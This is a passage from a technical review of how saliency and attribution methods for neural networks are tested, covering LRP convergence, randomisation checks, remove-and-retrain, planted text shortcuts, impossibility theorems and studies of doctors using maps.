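Take a layer with two units, A and B, above two units, 1 and 2. Under z-plus, A might pass 70% of its relevance to unit 1 and 30% to unit 2, while B passes 40% and 60%. These shares form a matrix with one column for each upper unit:

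Z = [0.7, 0.4; 0.3, 0.6], where the semicolon separates the rows.

Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying their matrices. If every layer has the same matrix, the relevance ends up as follows:

| Layers crossed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
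| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each extra layer averages the existing columns, and an average always lies between the values that go into it. After three layers, unit 1 receives between 55.6% and 58.3% of the relevance, however the layers above divide it. Those layers still set the total relevance, but software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides the total.

A matrix has rank 1 when all its columns are multiples of a single column. Sixt and colleagues proved that an endless product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only when the two upper units they represent share no lower unit. This lack of overlap is common in convolutional layers, where distant units receive input from separate patches, so convergence in these layers starts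 locally and spreads as the filters overlap. Real networks have finitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after about seven multiplications.

Negative entries remove the guarantee because they can undo the averaging. Each column of [2, 3; −1, −2] adds up to 1, so this matrix also conserves relevance, but applying it twice returns every set of relevances to its original values.

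### One map for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 ImageNet photographs with two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For one photograph, they used z-plus on VGG-16 to explain the logit for "Persian cat" and then the logit for "King Charles Spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 difference, which is based on absolute differences between pixels, was only 0.000371. The maps were practically identical, so they would not help explain why the network preferred one animal to the other.

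Across the 200 images, the researchers compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the weights produced the same two groups. They also sent pairs of random relevance values down from an upper layer and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Every modified backpropagation method they tested reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, an alpha-beta rule with unusually large settings. Even on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the median for z-plus was within a millionth of 1.

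DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Gradients do not converge, so integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM also avoid the problem, as does LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient × input on these networks. Methods that only alter the input avoid it because they don't use a modified backward pass. A method that avoids the problem can still be unfaithful. Sixt and colleagues mention a test by Hooker and colleagues that deletes pixels and then retrains the network. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than a random ranking.

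The researchers suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because most ImageNet photographs show one class of object, so a map that outlines the main object looks right whichever class the user asks about. The fault may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the network can rely on local signs of damage and the image contains no competing object.

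### What randomising from the top leaves in place

Binder and colleagues objected to using randomisation tests to rank methods. Five of the six had also worked on the original LRP paper, but their arguments can be checked without relying on LRP. They first pointed out that randomisation reversed the ranking from another test, in which they took 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the regions each method ranked highest with blurred patches. In that test, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did substantially better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

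One reason is that noise does well on a randomisation test. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for shared pattern:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two unrelated patches of noise, σ_AB is zero and the term is close to zero, which counts as a large change and so a good result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain their low similarity scores.

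A map that changes little when a network is partly randomised can still be faithful, because the network still contains trained layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and applied a mixture of LRP rules. The outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible in the maps, while lake and grass stayed mostly blank. They also randomised one late layer of ResNet-34. The 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values because the skip connection bypassed that layer, so a faithful map should hardly change.

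Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equal groups of units feed one unit through random weights, and activations in the first group are at least ten times those in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total matches or exceeds it is at most about 3%. With a hundred times as many units in the second group, this limit rises to 25%. The theorem covers only one unit, so any evidence that it applies to a whole network has to come from the experiments.

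Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect, not to rank methods that pass. This limit is fair, but it doesn't explain the cat and dog maps, where the network is fully trained and only the class in question changes. Good results on the deletion test don't rule out this fault, because a map that always outlines the object can do well on a photograph with one object.

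### Tasks that make the right map differ

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influences the outcome of the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should use the digit, but a random network may respond to it too, so similar maps from the two networks are little evidence about the method. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to test it.

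They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network labelled about 77% of these pairs correctly.

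Guided backpropagation passed the test on all these tasks. Its map for the pair of photographs highlighted the espresso after training, whereas maps from a random network and from one not trained on the pairs highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients did the same. The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network is therefore too strong, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between methods. But their evidence is mostly example maps, and they did not test LRP. Someone whose classifier is already in use can't choose a more revealing task, and on ordinary photographs the maps may still not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

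### Maps that drift towards the input

The rank-1 proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which can pass back negative numbers. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation for guided backpropagation and z-plus. Both methods filter out negative terms on the way back, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this pulls the map towards the input image.

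For example, suppose eight hidden units have weight vectors of equal length, spaced every 45 degrees around a circle, and the input points at 20 degrees. A ReLU is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input, so the active units are those at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Suppose the signals returning to these units are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The gradient adds the vectors with these signs and points at −67.5 degrees, almost perpendicular to the input. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative signals, so its result points at 0 degrees, 20 degrees from the input. With many units and random weights equally likely to point in any direction, the result approaches the direction of the input. Changing the random weights changes the returning signals, but the result still points close to the input, so the map looks much the same.

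Zheng and colleagues found this pattern on VGG-16. As they applied the filtering rules to more layers, the maps looked more like the input, especially in networks with random weights. Maps from the trained network lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the main object, so training did affect them.

They also tried to distinguish their explanation from the earlier ones. Setting most of the top weights to zero, rather than randomising them, removed much of the map's content. They take this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers affects the map. But removing so many connections can produce the zero or orthogonal columns that the rank-1 theorem excludes, so the experiment doesn't clearly contradict the theorem. In another experiment, they passed back relevance from only the largest tenth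 of the activations in a layer, then from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero ones. When they started from high layers, both gave nearly the same map. This counts against Binder and colleagues' proposal that large activations are the main cause. For z-plus, the rank-1 result also predicts this similarity.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the input the network uses, rather than giving each pixel a score. This interpretation may justify using the maps to see what information remains after the network's filtering, but it abandons the aim of dividing one class's score among the pixels.

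### Which LRP rules the criticism still reaches

The criticism applies fully to the z-plus rule in a deep network, and so to deep Taylor decomposition where it uses that rule. The common alpha-beta setting of α = 2 and β = 1 allows negative relevance, but it still converged on both large networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

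Using LRP-0 in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers solves part of the problem. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the final layers could then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but could not change which details were highlighted within them. On ResNet-50, even the regions hardly depended on the class, because the network averages over all locations before its only dense layer. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result depends on the class, but it is a small difference between two nearly identical maps.

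The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0, but LRP-0 has the noise and saturation of gradient × input. The epsilon rule with a small ε hardly differs from LRP-0, so the theorem shouldn't apply to it either. The gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and −2 and has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 passes back 3 and −2, gamma with γ = 1 passes back 1.5 and −0.5, and z-plus passes back 1 and 0. The theorem doesn't apply while negative shares remain, but a large γ makes them small. Binder and colleagues used the gamma rule in their VGG-16 experiment, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. The structure that survived randomisation there could come from the trained layers, as they argue, or partly from the rule.

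Hägele and colleagues used z-plus in the convolutional layers of their tissue networks, so the fine detail of their maps, including the relevance on immune cells, is open to this criticism. The criticism doesn't apply to the relevance on the copyright tag in the horse photographs, because the Fisher vector classifier had no deep stack of layers.

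## Tests with a known answer and a proof of limits, 2019 to 2024

A map that changes when the network's weights change may still highlight the wrong pixels. This is hard to check because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network uses. Comparing the map with human labels tests whether it looks plausible to people, and the deletion test can't separate the loss of evidence from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Several groups therefore altered the data or the network so that they knew at least part of the right answer in advance. A theorem from 2022 established a limit on what integrated gradients can reveal, however well the method does on such tests.

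### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the deletion test but retrained the network after each deletion. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes a map for every image in the training and test sets. It replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

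Nobody knows the right ranking of pixels in a photograph, so Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 input values, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking, and removed inputs in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative four were left.

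The difference was just as large on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced, averaged over five runs. Lower accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels.

| Pixels replaced first | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food-101 |
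|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random choice | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edges found by a simple filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.41% | 14.93% | 27.81% |

Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking at every other level of deletion too, partly because a ranking by signed value puts the strongest evidence against the class last. Those pixels stay in the image, and the new network can learn from them. Squaring the attributions, which ranks them by size alone, put integrated gradients slightly ahead of random. Averaging the squared maps over 15 noisy copies of each image helped far more, but Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future work. They did not test LRP, and they warn against applying their result for integrated gradients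 to other attribution methods.

The shape of the deleted area may partly explain this. The squared and averaged maps tended to remove whole objects, while integrated gradients removed pixels scattered across the image, which a new network can probably guess from their neighbours more easily than it can guess a whole object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under integrated gradients did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. It also found that smoothing the maps of its own method made them score as well as those of the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise reports poor results for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry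 maps in ROAR and a later variant called ROAD, and cites work from 2025 that still uses ROAR as a benchmark.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures which pixels hold information about the label, and only indirectly which ones the original network used. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful map ranks that pixel first, but when ROAR deletes it and trains a new network, the new network learns to use the other pixel and accuracy doesn't fall. A sharp fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence for a map, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it.

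### Photographs that cannot affect the score

Rao and colleagues' test allows firmer conclusions. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and cut the connections between each class score and three of the four, so any attribution on those three is an error. A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the cell still connected to the class score, so a perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one scores 0.25. They used photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps for each method in each version of the test. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, highlighted both.

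Integrated gradients scored almost perfectly, and so did LRP, unless the network was rearranged to include units that cancel each other out. But the test doesn't measure how attributions are distributed within the correct cell. A method that spread them evenly over the correct photograph would also get a perfect score, and Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient.

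Another version leaves the connections in place, so every photograph can affect every score. Here the two methods' results diverged. On the input pixels, the positive attributions from integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. The best method was LRP with the epsilon rule in the dense layers and mostly z-plus in the convolutional layers. With the gamma rule in place of z-plus, LRP did badly for γ up to 0.01 and well at the common setting of 0.25.

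Rao and colleagues think LRP does well here because suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs that the last layers assign. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding on VGG-16 that the final layers control only whole regions of the map. Each grid cell is a whole region, so such maps can do well on this test even if they lose detail within a cell. The right answer is also less certain when the connections are intact, because if two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may use the fur of one as evidence for the other.

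The poor score for integrated gradients comes largely from speckle. Rao and colleagues blurred its maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, and on VGG19 the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's. Blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel before the score discards the negative ones. The original map's totals over large areas therefore pointed to the right photograph, but its fine detail was hard to use.

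### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) invented tokens that never occur in ordinary text and added them to copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They labelled each copy according to these tokens alone. The copies enlarged each training set by 20%. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second token was also present. In the last, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

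They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts labeled according to the planted tokens, classifiers trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The results were similar when the shortcut contradicted the text's original label. This is strong evidence that a faithful ranking should put the planted tokens first.

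The test counts how many of the planted tokens rank first, for a single token, or in the first two places, for a pair. The table shows the share found in short film reviews. BERT is a language model built from attention layers, and an LSTM is an older design that reads a text word by word. All the integrated gradients figures come from explaining the logit.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
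|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, MASK (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

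For BERT, the plain gradient found almost every planted token, while integrated gradients missed many, whatever the baseline. For the LSTM, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient, which typically found only one token of a pair. A method that works on one network may therefore fail on another, and one that finds single tokens may miss pairs.

Settings that papers often leave out mattered too. With the MASK baseline, explaining BERT's probability instead of its logit lowered the share of single tokens found from 0.71 to 0.48. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients scored the same as gradient × input on all nine combinations of data and shortcut, so averaging along the path made no measurable difference. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. The gradient for each token is a vector, and scoring tokens by the average of its entries instead of its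 length cut the gradient's score on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41.

These figures come from one training run per classifier, on English texts with two possible labels. The test did not include LRP, and it covered only shortcuts that consist of particular words. A classifier might instead rely on a review's length or on how much two sentences overlap, and then no set of highlighted words would be the right answer. Because the length of a gradient has no sign, it can show that a token matters but not which label it supports.

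### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps help someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a spurious signal. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks, whose predictions changed in this way less than 10% of the time.

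Using SSIM, they compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For integrated gradients, the results were:

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it. But for dogs, they matched the ideal map almost as well when the network ignored the tag, so a user could easily wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. None of the tested methods reliably revealed when a network relied on a blurred background, which has no distinct outline to highlight.

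They compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag, to represent a user who doesn't know about it. The similarity for integrated gradients was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they would normally call weak. They still conclude that the maps give no clear warning. This is reasonable, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, a difference between two maps doesn't identify its cause, and a user rarely has a normal network for comparison.

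Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been told what signals to expect. Participants rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2, only when they had been given this warning and also saw results from TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept the user names. The study did not include integrated gradients, and none of the experiments included LRP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. It too compares explanations from networks with and without the fault. This is useful for ranking methods, but most users can't make that comparison.

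Adebayo and colleagues advise forming a suspicion first, then computing maps for images that contain the suspected signal and for the class it should favour.

### Why completeness can leave a user guessing

Each of these tests concerns particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about questions such as "would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score?" or "does the score react to small changes in this pixel?". Under the following conditions, no rule for answering such questions from the attributions alone is guaranteed to beat guessing:

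- The method is complete. (The baseline can be a single input or a collection of inputs, whose scores are then averaged.)
- The method is linear in a narrow sense. If the score is a sum of functions of one input each, the attribution of an input depends only on its own function.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the question is about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

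Functions of one variable are enough to show how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the question concerns values between 0.9 and 1.1. Straight lines connect the values in the table:

| Function | Score at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | score rises |
| B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | score falls |
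| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no change |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, however the function behaves between the baseline and the input. Suppose a user who sees 0.5 answers "the score rises" with probability q. The user is then right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. Functions that behave the same near the input can also have different attributions. If function A started from 1 at the baseline instead of 0.5, its attribution would be zero, even if it behaved the same near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because one can add functions of the other inputs to such a function without changing the attribution of its own input.

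Integrated gradients and Shapley values both meet the conditions on the method. The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes A, B and C, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity when the changes are small enough.

The attribution of 0.5 is still the correct change in the score between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast of what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if an input goes all the way to a single baseline value, but min(x₁, x₂) already shows that integrated gradients can get that wrong too.

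A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, but a trained network might never resemble function B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average case. They used the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The proof drops a term that vanishes only if the baseline values average zero. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree about 31% of the time.

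They then trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score changed. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method, including the gradient, was close to guessing, so completeness can't be the only cause there. Integrated gradients generally did better with each input's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

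### Whether any LRP rule meets the conditions

Bilodeau and colleagues did not discuss LRP, but one can check its rules against their definitions. No standard rule is both complete and linear on ReLU networks in general. LRP-0 is not complete when the network has biases. Without biases, it equals gradient × input and meets both conditions for a baseline of zero. But such networks are too simple for the theorem to apply. With one positive input, they can only multiply it by a constant, so they can't produce the bends in A, B and C.

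Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation but breaks linearity. For the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 at (3, 1), this version gives x₁ three quarters of the score of 3, or 2.25. Raising x₂ to 3 changes the attribution of x₁ to half of the new score of 5, or 2.5, although x₁ still adds 3 to the score. The z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules also fail, because they can give relevance to an input whose effects cancel completely.

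These rules can be unreliable even though they fail the conditions. Any rule that conserves relevance exactly must give the whole score to the only input of a one-variable network. It therefore gives 1 to A, B and C alike, so its user also has to guess. LRP-0 does better on this question because, in a ReLU network, the sign of its score shows the direction of the slope whenever the input is positive. It can do this because it does not conserve relevance.

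### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own proposal is to decide on the question first and then run the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try n random values in that range and see whether the score ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the network ignores the feature, this never gives a false alarm. If the feature does matter, the chance of detecting it is

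1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the range and L is the steepest slope the network can have. Limiting the slope rules out changes confined to an arbitrarily narrow spike. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The theorem still applies to complete and linear methods even with this limit.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can matter together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. The user must also specify which pixels to test. For the horse photographs, the map indicated that the tag might matter, and a single run of the classifier on the edited picture of the Ferrari was enough to test this.

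*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) assigns attributions to groups of features rather than to single features. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rich class of models. It also gives a positive result for grouped attributions. A group can represent a joint effect, as in min(x₁, x₂), but someone or something must first choose the groups.

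## Doctors and other readers given the maps, 2019 to 2023

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what anyone can conclude from attributions alone. A doctor who reads a map also sees the image under it and knows what disease looks like, so a hint about where to look may be enough, and even an imperfect map could give one. Testing this requires experiments with people. Some researchers have compared maps with areas that people marked, and others have measured how well people decide with and without a map.

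### Eye doctors with and without integrated gradients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, which doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten eye doctors grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The doctors were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow. They worked in three conditions: unaided, with a chart of a neural network's predictions for the five grades, and with the chart plus an integrated gradients map. Ankur Taly is one of the inventors of integrated gradients.

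The table shows how well the doctors separated moderate or worse disease from everything milder. Sensitivity is the share of moderate or worse cases they caught. Specificity is the share of the other cases, including mild disease, that they correctly graded as less than moderate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Unaided | Network's grades | Grades plus map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
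| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came with the grades. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people screened have moderate or worse disease. At these rates, doctors given the grades without the maps miss 12 or 13 of the 100 and raise 35 false alarms. With the maps as well, they find about one more patient and raise about five more false alarms, but the intervals overlap, so both differences are uncertain. Sayres and colleagues say sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. That is fair in percentage points, but false alarms were about a third more common with maps than in unaided reading.

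The results differed more clearly between patients with and without retinopathy of any degree. Grades plus maps made the doctors more accurate for patients with the disease (P < 0.001) and less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). Accuracy here meant agreement with a reference grade on the full scale.

Healthy eyes might be the problem because completeness means that the map normally colours something even on a healthy retina. The evidence that an eye is healthy is the absence of lesions, which has no particular location for the map to colour. A doctor could easily mistake a coloured patch for a lesion. Confirming this would require checking what the maps highlighted in the healthy eyes that doctors misgraded.

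How much the doctors gained also depended on their training. Unaided, the general ophthalmologists were 46.3% accurate and the retina specialists 62.3%, compared with 57.9% for the network, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*. With help, the general ophthalmologists rose to the network's level, but they could have done this by copying its grades, so their gain doesn't show that they understood its reasons. The specialists rose above the network's level, so they must have added something of their own. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* reports that they exceeded the network both with the grades alone and with the maps, so the maps were not essential to this either.

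For most cases, Sayres and colleagues found that doctors did only as well with the model's grades and maps as with the grades alone, which is the relevant comparison for judging the maps. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the trial as evidence that explanations can increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, which is true for some comparisons with unaided reading. Both the grades alone and the grades with maps made the doctors slower and more confident. The doctors sped up in every condition during the experiment, most of all with the maps, so some of the lost time may reflect unfamiliarity.

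The trial tested neither maps without grades nor irrelevant maps, so its results don't show whether the content of the maps mattered or whether any coloured overlay would have made the doctors look harder and find more disease.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Involving experts takes less work if they mark the images once and researchers then compare any number of maps with their marks. A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta did this in 2022 for ten conditions on chest X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They tested seven attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. One group of radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and the team scored both the maps and a second group of radiologists against these outlines.

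The second group matters because experts don't draw identical outlines. A common score divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. If two outlines are squares 10 millimetres wide, and one is 2 millimetres further right and 2 millimetres lower than the other, they share 64 square millimetres and cover 136. Their score is only 0.47, although both mark the same spot. Without a human score for comparison, a reader could mistake ordinary disagreement about edges for a failure of the map.

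Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that all seven methods located the abnormalities less well than the radiologists did. The team concluded that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. This is a sound warning against using a map to point out a lesion. The result is weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful to the networks, because a map can miss an outline for several reasons. Müller, Thoß and colleagues distinguish three such reasons in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*.

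First, the network may be using the wrong part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues' networks, for example, graded arthritis partly by a hospital tag. A faithful map would highlight the tag and so score badly against an outline of the knee joint, even though the fault is in the network.

Second, the network may use the right area while the map misrepresents it. Müller and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2023), who compared four attribution methods with maps of where people looked. The gaze maps were not explanations of the network, yet they scored much higher on fidelity to it than the attribution maps did. Apparently the network's processing agreed fairly well with human vision, and the attribution methods failed to show this.

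Third, the people may have marked the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues (2019), whose study Müller and colleagues also describe, asked people to rank 50 pieces of a scene picture by their relevance to the scene's class. People ranked pieces of the main object first and neglected the surroundings, which a network's map weighted more heavily. Other people then saw the pieces one by one, and they needed fewer to name the scene when the network had chosen the pieces than when people had. A radiologist's outline on an X-ray may have a similar limit, because it marks the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network could judge the heart's size from its edges alone.

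An overlap score can't separate these cases. That requires altering the image, for example by covering the tag or the lesion, and checking whether the network's score changes. The distinction still matters in research on retinal photographs. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) use Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to ask whether networks apply the same criteria as human graders, which they say nobody had investigated. They study what the networks use rather than what doctors decide when they see a map, so their work doesn't affect the result of the 2019 trial.

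### Recognising an object from a few pixels

Researchers who use everyday photographs can recruit lay people instead of radiologists and test whether the highlighted pixels are enough to identify the object. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, built a website where each round began with an almost black picture. Every four seconds, the site uncovered more of the picture, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest. Participants had one minute to type the name of the object. Seventy-six people registered and completed 3,836 rounds, using 102 pictures from 17 classes such as bald eagle, school bus and airliner.

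The researchers compared three kinds of machine explanation for a ResNet-50: LRP, occlusion and ProtoPNet. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had used, covers patches of the picture. ProtoPNet is a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are example parts learned in training. The researchers reduced each ProtoPNet explanation to a map of where the best-matching prototype fitted. The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players uncover the parts of a picture they think will help a network recognise it.

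| Order of uncovering | Average pixels shown | Average number of answers | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ClickMe) | 3,007 | 1.63 | 81% |
| LRP | 3,332 | 1.49 | 84% |
| Occlusion | 3,146 | 1.49 | 75% |
| ProtoPNet | 4,662 | 1.55 | 88% |

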